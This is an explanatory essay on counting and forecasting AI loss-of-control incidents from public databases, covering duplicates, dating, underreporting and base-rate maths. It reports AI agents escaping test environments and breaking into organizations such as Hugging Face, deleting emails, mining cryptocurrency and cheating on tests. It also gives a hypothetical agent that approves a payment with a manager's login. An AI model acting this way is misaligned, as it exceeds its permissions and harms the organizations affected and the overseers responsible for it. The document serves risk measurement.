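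A single ID can cover many instances. The page for Incident 1604 links to a September 2026 record, filed under one ID, of OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts "in 53 Instances". Whether to count this as 1 or 53 again depends on the exposure.

Two IDs can share a source and still describe different events. The AIID's editors attached one abridged version of Anthropic's September report to all four of the company's cases. A program that merged IDs that share a source would count those four break-ins as one.

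### Which date a record has

Reports and records lag behind events, so editors have to choose which date to give a record. Atherton and McGregor tell them to use the date of the event if they can. For an ongoing episode, editors use the date of the earliest known harm. If the event's date is unknown, they fall back on the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then on the date of the first public report, and finally on the publication date of the main source.

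This works well for Hugging Face. The editors inferred July 11 from the company's account of an intrusion over the weekend, and that date is within a few days of when the agents first got past OpenAI's controls. For the three Anthropic cases, the company had disclosed only that the incidents went as far back as April, so the AI Incident Database (AIID) dates all three July 30, the day of the disclosure. The editors explain this choice in a note and add that they created the ID for Incident 1627 on August 7. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, but the AIID lists it under September, when Anthropic disclosed it.

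The table below shows how this affects a monthly series of these four cases and the Hugging Face attack. The middle column uses the January, April and July dates the companies gave, and places the two remaining Anthropic cases in May and June for illustration.

| Month in 2026 | Events by when they could have happened | Events by AIID date |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 |
| February | 0 | 0 |
| March | 0 | 0 |
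| April | 1 | 0 |
| May | 1 | 0 |
| June | 1 | 0 |
| July | 1 | 4 |
| August | 0 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 1 |

Both columns add up to five events. By AIID date, there were none until July and then a sudden burst, which someone could easily read as the moment when models became dangerous. A forecaster who extended July's figure would expect 48 such events a year, while one who extended the other column's steady rate of one a month from April to July would expect 12. The jump reflects only when the events were disclosed, since Anthropic found several old cases in one review.

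AIM's dates cause a different distortion. They tend to follow the news, which makes incidents that happened over a short period look as if they continued for months. The three Anthropic break-ins appear there in July and again in September, and a three-day attack on Hugging Face has records in July, August and September.

A forecaster can avoid inventing precise dates by recording the earliest and latest possible month for each event and spreading the event evenly between them. Each of the two Anthropic cases without a known month would add a quarter of an event to each month from April to July, bringing the monthly totals to 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. This avoids showing a trend that the evidence can't support. Spreading events this way doesn't change the yearly rate, as long as each event's possible months all fall in the same year.

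### Counting causes as well as events

Five separate break-ins can have the same cause. A spokesperson for Irregular, the contractor in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases, called them "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In the OpenAI case, a model compromised a website that had the same name as the fictional target in Irregular's challenge. Anthropic's Incident 1627 also involved a matching name, so the matches may have resulted from the exercise's design.

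News outlets disagree about which cases belong to this group. The Next Web (2026) treated the companies' disclosures, including the Hugging Face attack, as one story about a single point of failure. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* likewise attributed every incident known at the time to Irregular's test environment. The Record treated the Hugging Face attack as separate, a real escape from OpenAI's own sandbox, and OpenAI's technical report supports that. Irregular said its own cases did not involve a sandbox escape, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

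Sorting the tests with outside effect by how the agents reached the outside world gives this:

| How the agents got out | Cases | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular left a connection open | Anthropic's three July cases, OpenAI's website case, Meta's case | 5 |
| Agents broke through OpenAI's controls | Hugging Face | 1 |
| Researchers allowed internet access on purpose | AISI's runs | 1 |
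| Unclear | Anthropic's January case, Google's case, the German wiki | 3 |

That makes ten events, with between three and six causes, depending on whether the three unclear cases share causes with the others or each had its own. ITPro found Google on Irregular's list of customers, which is a reason to ask about the Google case but not evidence of what caused it.

The number of causes, three to six, is a better guide to how often a new way out will appear. The number of events per cause, between 1.7 and 3.3 here, indicates how far the damage spreads before someone notices. Half of the ten events came from a connection that Irregular says is no longer an open issue, so ten is probably too high a forecast for next year.

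The event count for Irregular could still rise. The company declined to tell The Record whether the problem had affected other clients. Any such cases would be new events with the same cause, and the AIID might date them by their disclosure, months after the tests took place.

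## Estimating what the collections miss

Removing false stories, simulations and duplicates can only lower a count. Events that never reached a collection are an error in the other direction, so a raw count may be too high or too low. It depends on two shares:

raw count ÷ true number = share of real events that the collection has ÷ share of its records that are real, separate events

Suppose a search returns 100 records, and careful checking shows that they describe 40 separate events. If the collection includes 10% of all such events, the true number is 400, four times the raw count. If it includes 80%, the true number is 50, half the raw count. A forecaster can count the separate events by reading the records, but the share of all events that the collection includes is much harder to estimate because it depends on events that nobody wrote down.

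### Five filters between an event and a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The first five can stop an event before any editor sees it, and the last is the database's own definition of an incident.

In a hypothetical case, a freight company's AI agent is allowed to prepare payments but not approve them. One payment is about to be late, so the agent approves it with a manager's saved login. The company owed the money, and nobody loses anything.

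1. Detection: someone has to notice. The amount is correct and the supplier is happy, so there is no reason to look. (Even break-ins can go unnoticed, as they did at two of the organizations that Claude models attacked.)
2. Attribution: someone has to realize that an AI system did it. The log shows the manager's name, so an auditor would probably suspect a shared password.
3. Recording: someone has to make a record, and it has to survive. Staff who trace the approval to the agent may simply change its permissions, close the ticket and let the logs expire.
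4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The company has little to gain from telling a journalist.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. If an employee describes the episode in a talk at a trade conference, AIM's news feed and the AIID's volunteers will probably both miss it.

Even then, the AIID's editors would probably reject the case because nobody suffered harm.

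Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these stages multiply. If half of all such events passed each of the first three stages and a tenth passed each of the last two, 1 in 800 would be recorded. But those pass rates are guesses, and if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 25 to 1 in 25,600. That range spans a factor of about 1,000, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The stages are useful for identifying where events are lost, but they can't be used to calculate a correction.

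### What companies disclose

Disclosure is the filter with the most evidence. US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared those filings with incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. The companies had reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7%.

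All 1,901 incidents had already become public some other way, so that percentage isn't the share of all incidents that get disclosed. It does suggest that outsiders usually have to reveal an incident, and when an agent oversteps inside a company, there may be no outsider who knows. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed several of the 2026 break-ins themselves.

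Reporting laws may not add much to the public collections. According to Mengesha and colleagues, serious-incident reports under the EU's AI Act go to authorities that have no mandate to publish them. California's law covers loss-of-control events, but only at a handful of frontier developers, and it doesn't require public disclosure either. Officials could therefore learn of events that never appear in a public collection.

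Car crashes show how much mandatory reporting can add. The US road safety regulator requires certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 relevant reports for 2025. That is more than a third of the number of separate incidents of every kind that the AIID and AIAAIC together gathered worldwide from 2016 to September 2026, which Allmendinger and colleagues put at 2,872. However, most of the crashes only damaged property, and some may have more than one report.

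### Who finds the reports

The people who run the AIID don't present it as a complete count, as Atherton's remarks to Time made clear. One of them, Sean McGregor, co-wrote the paper by Mengesha and colleagues, which estimates that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied who takes responsibility after AI causes harm, using 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 attached reports downloaded in March 2025. They warn that the incidents are neither complete nor representative, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, and the reports in it are almost all in English.

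The number of reports per incident isn't a reliable measure of the incident's importance either. It ranged from 1 to 58, and often one prolific submitter had added most of an incident's reports. One such submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that, as of May 2024, the top seven entries in the AIID's list of submitters accounted for about 70% of its 657 incidents. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may be many people, but four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents. Atherton had submitted 149, or 23%. If one of these people changes jobs or becomes interested in a new subject, the yearly count could change a good deal even if the actual number of incidents stays the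 same.

Agarwal and Nene also found signs of overcounting. They filtered AIAAIC's list for 2024 entries with a global reach and judged that three of the six results might not qualify as AI incidents under some definitions. One was about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. The other two were about the data Adobe and OpenAI had used to train models. AIAAIC includes controversies on purpose, so these may not be errors under its own rules. Six cases are also too few to generalize from. Even in a random sample, three out of six would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 12% and 88%.

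Some events are missing only because they are recent. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date when a harm began with the date under which a database listed the incident. Where they knew both, the listed date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of the incidents it was more than 485 days later. A forecaster who counts this year's events in December will therefore miss many that the collections will later add, and the last few months may look quieter than they were.

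### Attention over time

Public attention can change an incident count even if the events stay the same. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* when they looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. (The lead author works for an AI insurer.) In one comparison, AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level.

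That result could mean that AI became more than 11 times safer per dollar, that the share of incidents reaching the AIID fell by the same factor, or some mixture of both. Trout and colleagues describe two opposing biases in the AIID data. As more people use AI, public attention grows and more incidents are reported, which makes incidents seem to rise with use. But as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy, so a growing share goes unreported. They suspect that underreporting "heavily dominates", but they didn't measure it.

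The overall finding that use is growing faster than incidents held in 44 of the 45 checks that left out one or two data sources. This shows that no single source produced the result, but it can't show how many incidents went unreported.

A comparison that doesn't depend on journalists showed a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. However, the comparison covers just one year, and a company that puts more effort into finding violations will find more of them.

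Public attention also affects whether loss-of-control incidents are detected. Anthropic might never have searched its old evaluation runs without the publicity about the Hugging Face attack.

### Why spectacular events are over-recorded and most events are missing

Collections can favor spectacular behavior and still miss most loss-of-control behavior. The first is about shares within a collection, and the second is about absolute numbers. Suppose that in one year AI agents do 10 spectacular things, such as breaking into a well-known company, and 1,000 dull ones, such as opening files they have no permission to read:

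| Kind of event | True number | In the collection | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacular | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Dull | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,010 | 13 | 1.3% |

Spectacular events are 1% of what happened but 62% of the 13 records. Removing some of them would restore the balance but lower a total that is already far too low. It is better to correct the count for each kind of event separately, if there is any basis for estimating its recording rate.

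The same arithmetic could apply to laboratory tests. AI companies can search the transcripts they keep of their evaluations, as Anthropic did, while a freight company may never check its agent's logins. If the first row of the table were tests with outside effects and the second were events in deployment, someone reading the records might conclude that most loss of control happens in laboratories, even though 99% of it happened elsewhere.

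### Both errors in one case

Mengesha and colleagues have a case study with figures for both overcounting and undercounting, although it concerns chatbots and self-harm, not loss of control. They wanted to know how often AI systems encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with US users who seek support. They used a language model to search AIM and the AIID for matching records, and compared the results with an estimate from data on use:

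| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, raw matches | 8 | 77 |
| AIM, separate individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| AIID, raw matches | 2 | 12 |
| Estimate from data on use | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Most of AIM's 77 matches for 2025 were duplicates or general stories about the problem. The AIID's 12 matches included three reports of safety tests, three composite stories and six individual cases. Tests made up a quarter of the AIID's matches even though its rules exclude most tests that harm nobody.

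The estimate in the last row relies mainly on OpenAI's figures for how many users have such conversations and how often its models respond badly. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that these figures also apply to other companies' chatbots. They gave their estimates of harm an uncertainty factor of two, which is far smaller than the gap between 3 and 4,000,000.

But the rows count different things. AIM's individual cases involve suicide, violence or self-harm, while the estimate of 4 million counts conversations, most of which may have led to no injury. The estimate would therefore be the wrong number for forecasting deaths, but AIM's raw count, even with its duplicates, is far too low for forecasting how often chatbots respond badly.

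AIM's raw matches rose almost tenfold while the estimate rose only 1.7-fold, so a collection can greatly understate the number of events and still exaggerate their growth.

Loss of control has a similar gap between behavior and consequences. Like those conversations, cases in which an agent oversteps without hurting anybody will rarely appear in collections built around harm.

### Estimating a total from two lists

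If two lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap can give an estimate of how many events both missed. Epidemiologists call this capture-recapture. Suppose list A has 20 events, list B has 15, and 10 are on both. List B has found half of list A's events. If it finds events independently of list A, it should have found about half of all events, so its 15 events suggest a total of 30:

estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

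Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of events on both. The two lists contain 25 separate events, so about five are missing from both.

The method underestimates the total if both lists depend on the same news stories. Suppose 60 events happened and journalists reported only 30 of them, so the other 30 can't appear on either list. The lists could still have 20 and 15 events with 10 in common, and the estimate would again be 30, which is correct for events in the news but half the true total. The estimate falls further if the editors of both lists tend to pick the same famous stories.

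The table shows what several errors would do to the example:

| What goes wrong | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Both lists favor the same famous stories | 20 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Both lists include the same 4 simulated episodes | 24 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Only list B includes 10 simulated episodes | 20 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| List B has two records for every event | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
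| The forecaster fails to recognize half the matches | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 |

In the second row, the estimate is no higher than the number of separate events already on the lists, so the lists would seem to have missed nothing. The errors can also cancel out, so a plausible estimate isn't evidence that the lists are clean. A forecaster has to remove simulations and duplicates before using the formula.

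Lists with different entry rules cause the opposite problem. METR's list includes cases of agents cheating on tests, which the AIID's rules usually exclude, so very few events could be on both lists. The small overlap would produce a very large estimate, mostly because of the difference in rules.

### How much the real collections overlap

Two studies from 2026 merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. Allmendinger and colleagues ended up with 9,001 separate incidents: 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC, and another 6,129 added by AIM. When an AIM record matched an incident in the other two collections, they merged it into that incident, so these totals don't show how much the collections overlap.

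The two-list estimate depends heavily on how many of the 2,872 incidents are also in AIM. If 1,000 were, AIM would have 7,129 incidents in total and the estimate would be about 20,500. If 2,000 were, the estimate would be about 11,700. Neither estimate would be reliable, because all three collections depend mainly on the news.

The totals are more useful for measuring overcounting. AIM must have between 6,129 separate incidents, if there is no overlap with the other collections, and 9,001, if the overlap is complete. Its website listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards that September, two to three times the number of separate incidents. Hazards account for much of the difference.

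In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They also excluded duplicates, so we can't calculate the overlap from these counts. The counts do show how unequal the collections are, with AIM supplying 86% of the incidents.

There is direct evidence that the lists aren't independent. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents. Those 25 are likely to be on both lists as a result, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

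A better second list would collect its cases through a different channel. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with private data from policyholders. A company might tell its insurer about a failure it would never disclose to a journalist. Insurance claims would still miss the unauthorized approval by the freight company's agent, because it cost nothing.

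### The net direction of error

None of these studies measured the net error for loss-of-control behavior. Mengesha and colleagues consider even a database that overcounts some incidents to be a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Trout and colleagues also suspect that underreporting is the larger error. Both are judgments about AI failures in general, but there are good reasons to expect different answers for different kinds of loss of control:

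- Raw search results for a famous event are probably too high, as AIM's duplicate records of the Hugging Face attack show.
- A cleaned list of tests with outside effects is probably too low, but perhaps not by much for a company that has searched its transcripts thoroughly. The gap could be larger at companies that haven't.
- A cleaned list of deployment events with outside victims is probably further off, since the victim may not notice or may not realize that an AI system was responsible.
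- A count of agents that overstep inside a company and harm nobody is probably far too low, because such events face all five filters and then entry rules that require harm.

Once a forecaster has removed everything that doesn't belong, missing events are the main remaining error, so the cleaned count is best treated as a minimum. The true number isn't necessarily huge, because the collections would also have very few cases if agents almost never overstepped in ordinary use. A forecaster can't tell from the records alone whether events are rare or unreported.

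Sampling agents' logs directly could help, because it avoids every filter except detection and attribution. Suppose a company had run a million sessions, and reviewers checked 10,000 of them at random and found three cases of an agent exceeding its authority. The best estimate for that company would be 300 cases, even if the incident collections contained none.

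## Calculating a base rate and its effect on a forecast

Few forecasters can sample a company's logs, so most have to start from public records. Whether they should clean those records first depends on how the forecast question will be resolved. Forecasting sites resolve a question by a rule, fixed in advance, that names the source or kind of event that will decide the answer.

### What settles the question

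Some forecasting questions resolve on the count a database publishes. *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, asked how many healthcare records AIM would show for February through May 2026. Its text lists 59 incidents and hazards for the same months of 2024 and 103 for 2025. Those totals include any hazards, tests and duplicates that AIM's software recorded, and so will the 2026 total. A forecaster who cleaned the 103 records and removed half would expect about 52 in 2026, which is in the "fewer than 75" range that the site's forecasters gave a 0% chance.

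On the question's first day, those forecasters relied much more on the level of the past counts than on the trend. They gave a 72.5% probability to a total between 105 and 134 and only 2% to a total of 165 or more, although AIM's count had risen by 75% the year before and the same rise again would have brought it to about 180.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has a similar question about money. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The question counts only reported losses, so the FBI's past totals are the right data to forecast from, even though true losses are probably higher.

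Other questions resolve on events in the world. The institute also asked for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. A question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion. Neither question resolves on a collection's total, so a forecaster needs a cleaned list and has to apply the question's own threshold to each event on it.

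Many questions fall between these two kinds. A market on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, requires a "credible, documented incident" in 2026 in which an AI system loses control and directly causes more than $100 million in damage. An undocumented event can't settle this market, so the forecaster should remove simulations and duplicates but shouldn't add anything for events that the collections miss. Late discoveries do matter, though. One commenter asked whether an incident from before the market opened would count if somebody uncovered it later, and the answer was yes.

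Small differences in a question's wording can change which past events count toward the base rate. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* counts attempts to cause significant harm, and its definition of "attempts" is broad enough to include a chatbot advising people not to install security updates. The market's probability was 89% in July 2025. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excludes incidents caused by user or operator error, which would remove some cases that the AIID accepts.

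Soon after its survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute had to decide whether an event counted under one of its questions. It had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count, because both models had already been released. Anyone who looks for precedents has to apply the same rule and leave out past restrictions on models that were already public.

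### Counts published as trends

Published annual counts often appear as a trend, without a forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights a continued rise in documented AI incidents, from 233 in the AIID for 2024 to 362 for 2025. These figures are a suitable base rate for forecasting the count in next year's edition of the same chart, but the 55% rise in recorded incidents doesn't show that harm rose by 55%.

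Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes an earlier version of the AIID series and warns that the AIID keeps revising its counts for past years. These revisions can distort even a forecast of records. Suppose the AIID's editors add 60 older cases to 2025, bringing its count to 422, and someone compares that with a 2026 count taken on January 1, 2027. The 2026 count would not yet include such late additions, so a real rise could look like a fall. The fair comparison is with the 2025 count as it stood on January 1, 2026, which requires a dated copy. Atherton and McGregor advise anyone who audits the AIID from a backup to record the backup's date.

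Charts that pool several collections can count the same incident more than once. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* draws its yearly bars from the AIID, AIAAIC, AIM and news reports. The three collections overlap, so a total is meaningful only after their records have been merged. Adding a collection partway through the period a chart covers also makes the later bars taller, even if the events themselves haven't changed.

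An informal rate can come from a much shorter list. Krueger's (2026) opinion piece for Fortune, *Rogue AI is already here*, described three incidents in three weeks: an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, the Meta director's emails were deleted, and a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. "Three in three weeks is a pattern," he wrote. At that rate, a year would have 52 incidents.

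But Krueger chose which three-week period to count only after the incidents had happened. If such incidents occur at a steady average of one a month, any particular three-week period has only about a 3% chance of containing three or more, but the chance that a year includes at least one three-week period with that many is about 70%. A cluster of three is therefore weak evidence of a rate of one a week. It does support Krueger's other claim, that rogue AI is no longer hypothetical, because a single real case would be enough to show that.

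### From a count to a probability

For a question about events, the rate is:

rate = qualifying events ÷ (chance of being recorded × exposure)

The chance of at least one event in a future period of length T is then:

chance = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

Here exp(−rate × T) is about 2.718 raised to the power −(rate × T), and it gives the chance of no events in a period of length T. If we divide the period into many short slices, each has a tiny chance of containing an event. The chance that every slice stays empty is the product of their separate chances of staying empty, and this product approaches exp(−rate × T) as the slices get shorter. The formula assumes that the rate is steady and that one event doesn't make another more likely.

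Take an invented collection that gained 12 records about loss of control in the past year. Three describe simulated episodes, seven describe the same break-in, and two describe other real events. That makes three qualifying events. Assume too that the collection includes only half of all such events. The right rate depends on the question:

| Question | Rate per month | Chance next month | Chance next year | Expected number next year |
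|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the collection add a record? | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 | 63% | Nearly 100% | 12 |
| Will an event happen that the collection records? | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 | 22% | 95% | 3 |
| Will an event happen, recorded or not? | 3 ÷ (0.5 × 12) = 0.5 | 39% | Nearly 100% | 6 |

A forecaster who used the raw count would put the chance of a recorded event next month at 63%, when the records support only 22%. Most of that error comes from the duplicates. Removing only the simulated episodes would leave nine records and lower the chance to 53%, while merging only the seven duplicates would leave six records and lower it to 39%.

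For a forecast of all events, the raw count is too high by a factor of two instead of four, because the events missing from the collection offset part of the excess. If the collection included only a quarter of events, the two errors would happen to cancel and the raw rate would be correct.

The length of the forecast period also determines how much the error matters. Over a full year, the raw rate gives a probability of nearly 100% and the cleaned rate gives 95%, a difference that would rarely change what a forecaster does. The gap is widest at about eight weeks, where the raw rate gives 84% and the cleaned rate 37%. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, penalizes the square of the error, so the penalty for using the raw rate is nearly 70 times as large on the one-month question as on the one-year question.

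The raw rate predicts 12 events next year and the cleaned rate predicts three, and forecasting over a longer period does not change this fourfold ratio. Someone deciding how many investigators to hire needs the *number* of events, so the raw count would be badly wrong even though both rates make at least one event almost certain.

### How uncertain a small count is

Three events are very little evidence. To allow for that, a forecaster can describe the unknown rate with a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative. The curve has two settings, called shape and rate. Starting with a shape of 0.5 and a rate near 0 is like starting with half an imaginary event in almost no time, so the real data soon outweigh it. The forecaster then adds the number of events to the shape and the months of observation to the rate, which here gives 3.5 and 12. The chance of at least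 one recorded event in the next t months becomes:

chance = 1 − (12 ÷ (12 + t))^3.5

For one month, this method gives about 24%, slightly more than the 22% from the simple formula. For a year, it gives 91%, slightly less than the simple formula's 95%, because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is low and last year's count was high by chance.

With 95% probability, the true rate of recorded events is between 0.07 and 0.67 a month, so the chance of one next month is between 7% and 49%. That range is wider than the fourfold error from counting every record. Cleaning the list is still worthwhile, because more data would narrow the range but not reduce the error. Ten years of similar records would contain 30 real events and narrow the range to between 0.17 and 0.35 a month, but counting every record would still give a rate of 1 a month.

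Forecasts of all events, recorded or not, are also uncertain because the chance that an event is recorded is uncertain. If that chance could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, the rate could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1 event a month, even if the count of three had no uncertainty. The chance of at least one event next month could then be anywhere from 28% to 63%. Publishing that range is more honest than assuming that 50% of events are recorded and reporting only the resulting 39% chance.

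### When there are no events

A count of zero also allows a calculation. If the true rate were high, a long quiet period would be unlikely, so the quiet period sets an upper limit. The usual choice is the rate at which the chance of seeing nothing in n periods is 5%:

exp(−rate × n) = 0.05, so rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 12 months without an event, the upper limit is 0.25 a month. This equals the cleaned rate in the invented example, which came from three events in a year, so a year with no events doesn't quite rule out that rate. If the collection records only half of events, the limit doubles to 0.5. A best guess would be lower than the limit. With the same gamma starting point, a year without events gives about a 4% chance of an event in the next month, compared with 22% at the upper limit of 0.25.

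The rule works for runs as well as months. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, so the upper limit on their rate is 3 ÷ 44, or about 7% a run. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in 3% of its runs, which is below that limit, so the 44 runs don't show that the five models were any safer. Pooling the runs also treats the five models as one, and one of them could have a much higher rate.

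### Events that arrive together

All of these formulas assume that events are independent, but records of AI incidents aren't. Stanford HAI reports that AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, a monthly peak, when its six-month average was 326. If records arrived independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the monthly count would be the square root of 326, or about 18, and nearly every month would fall between 290 and 362. January was about six standard deviations above the average. Growth may explain part of the gap, but news coverage that produces many records at once would also raise the count.

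Real events cluster too when they share a cause. Of the ten tests with outside effect in the count of causes, five came through connections that the same contractor had left open. A forecaster can widen the margin of error by adding up the squares of the cluster sizes and taking the square root:

- Ten separate events: √10 ≈ 3.2, so the count is 10 ± 3.2.
- One cluster of five and five single events: √(25 + 5) ≈ 5.5, so the count is 10 ± 5.5.

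The margin is about 70% wider in the second case, and even that is a rough estimate, because it relies on a single cluster of five and the next cluster could have twenty.

Clustering also makes both quiet months and months with several events more likely. Ten independent events a year would give a 57% chance of at least one in the next month. If the same ten events came from six independent causes, and each cause produced its events within a month, the chance would be 39%. The 63% in the invented example is also too high, even as a forecast of records, because seven of the 12 records came from one break-in.

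A forecaster should therefore use the rate of causes to estimate whether an episode will happen at all, and the rate of events, with the wider margin, to estimate how many organizations it will affect.

### Choosing the exposure

Calendar months are the easiest exposure to measure, and they work well while the amount of AI use stays about the same. When use is growing quickly, different exposures can make the same history look like a rise or a fall. These figures are invented:

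| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 4 | 10 |
| Agent runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Average length of a run | Half an hour | 2 hours |
| Events per month | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Events per million runs | 4 | 1 |
| Events per million hours | 8 | 0.5 |

Monthly events rose 2.5-fold, while the rate per run fell by 75% and the rate per hour by 94%. All three trends are correct, but the monthly count measures what outsiders experience, and the two rates measure how the agents behave.

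Mengesha and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support for such thoughts in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimates, the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, although the number of bad conversations grew by two thirds. (The paper gives the relative change correctly as about 0.55 but prints the division upside down, as 3 ÷ 1.7.)

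When they allowed for errors in these estimates, the conclusion became much less certain. In a simulation, use grew while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of cases. Harm per conversation rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% had no clear classification.

Choosing a measure of use can be as hard as counting incidents. Trout and colleagues combined several series into an index of use and found that incidents involving frontier AI grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level. The index would have grown 34-fold without ChatGPT's weekly users and 15-fold without Gemini's monthly users. Every series in it has known faults. Counts of users don't measure how much each person does, and counts of tokens, the units of text that models process, rise when models reason at greater length about the same task. Trout and colleagues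 accept that three annual points can't establish a trend.

The best measure of exposure depends on what gives an event a chance to occur. If every action an agent takes carries some risk, exposure is best measured in hours or actions, because a long run has more opportunities than a short one. If the danger is a badly configured test environment, the number of environments matters more than the number of runs. A properly isolated environment might produce no break-ins even over ten times as many runs as Anthropic reviewed in July.

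Mengesha and colleagues suggest writing the question in a fixed form before looking for data: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in a given time? For loss of control, the question could be "Among agent sessions with permission to change a company's files, in how many does the agent exceed its authority per quarter?" The denominator is then the number of such sessions in a quarter, so a count of all chatbot users would be the wrong one to use.

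### When the past rate goes out of date

A correct base rate can still produce a bad forecast if the world has changed since the events used to calculate it. Three kinds of change matter most for AI agents.

Models change within months, so a yearly average can differ greatly from the current rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated, from OpenAI's figures, that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of difficult self-harm conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Their average for 2025 was 33%, about four times the rate at the end of the year. A forecast for 2026 based on that average would have predicted far too many conversations with undesired responses, unless use had grown fourfold or the improvement had reversed.

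Permissions can change even faster than models. If a company lets its agents approve payments as well as prepare them, the agents can have more ways to overstep, even with the same model and the same number of runs. A rate from before the change is almost useless for forecasting how often agents will approve payments without authority, because they couldn't approve payments then.

Disclosure affects only the number of recorded incidents, which new reporting channels could raise. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 forecasters gave a 58.5% chance that such a list will exist at the start of 2030. The OECD is also developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to AIM, which now relies on news. Each addition could sharply increase AIM's count without any new harm.

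A forecaster can write these changes out as separate factors:

next year's recorded events = last year's × growth in use × change in rate per use × change in share recorded

Suppose three events were recorded last year. If use grows fourfold, agents become half as likely to overstep in each run, and the share of events recorded rises by half, the forecast is 3 × 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 9 recorded events. A forecast of all events, recorded or not, would start from the estimated true count instead of three and leave out the 1.5. Each factor is a guess, but writing them out separately lets readers see which one they dispute.

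Using only recent data is another way to track a changing rate, but it makes the estimate less precise. If a forecaster keeps only the last three months and they contain one event, the 95% range for the monthly rate runs from 0.04 to 1.6. The top of that range is more than 40 times the bottom, compared with about ten times for the full year.

### What some forecasters use instead

Trout and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for insurers' usual method of setting prices from years of accumulated claims. They note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so by the time the claims are in, the agents that caused them are out of date. They recommend using test results as "quasi-actuarial" data to help set prices. Tests can cover a model that nobody has used yet, but an insurer would still need to estimate how often the tested situation arises.

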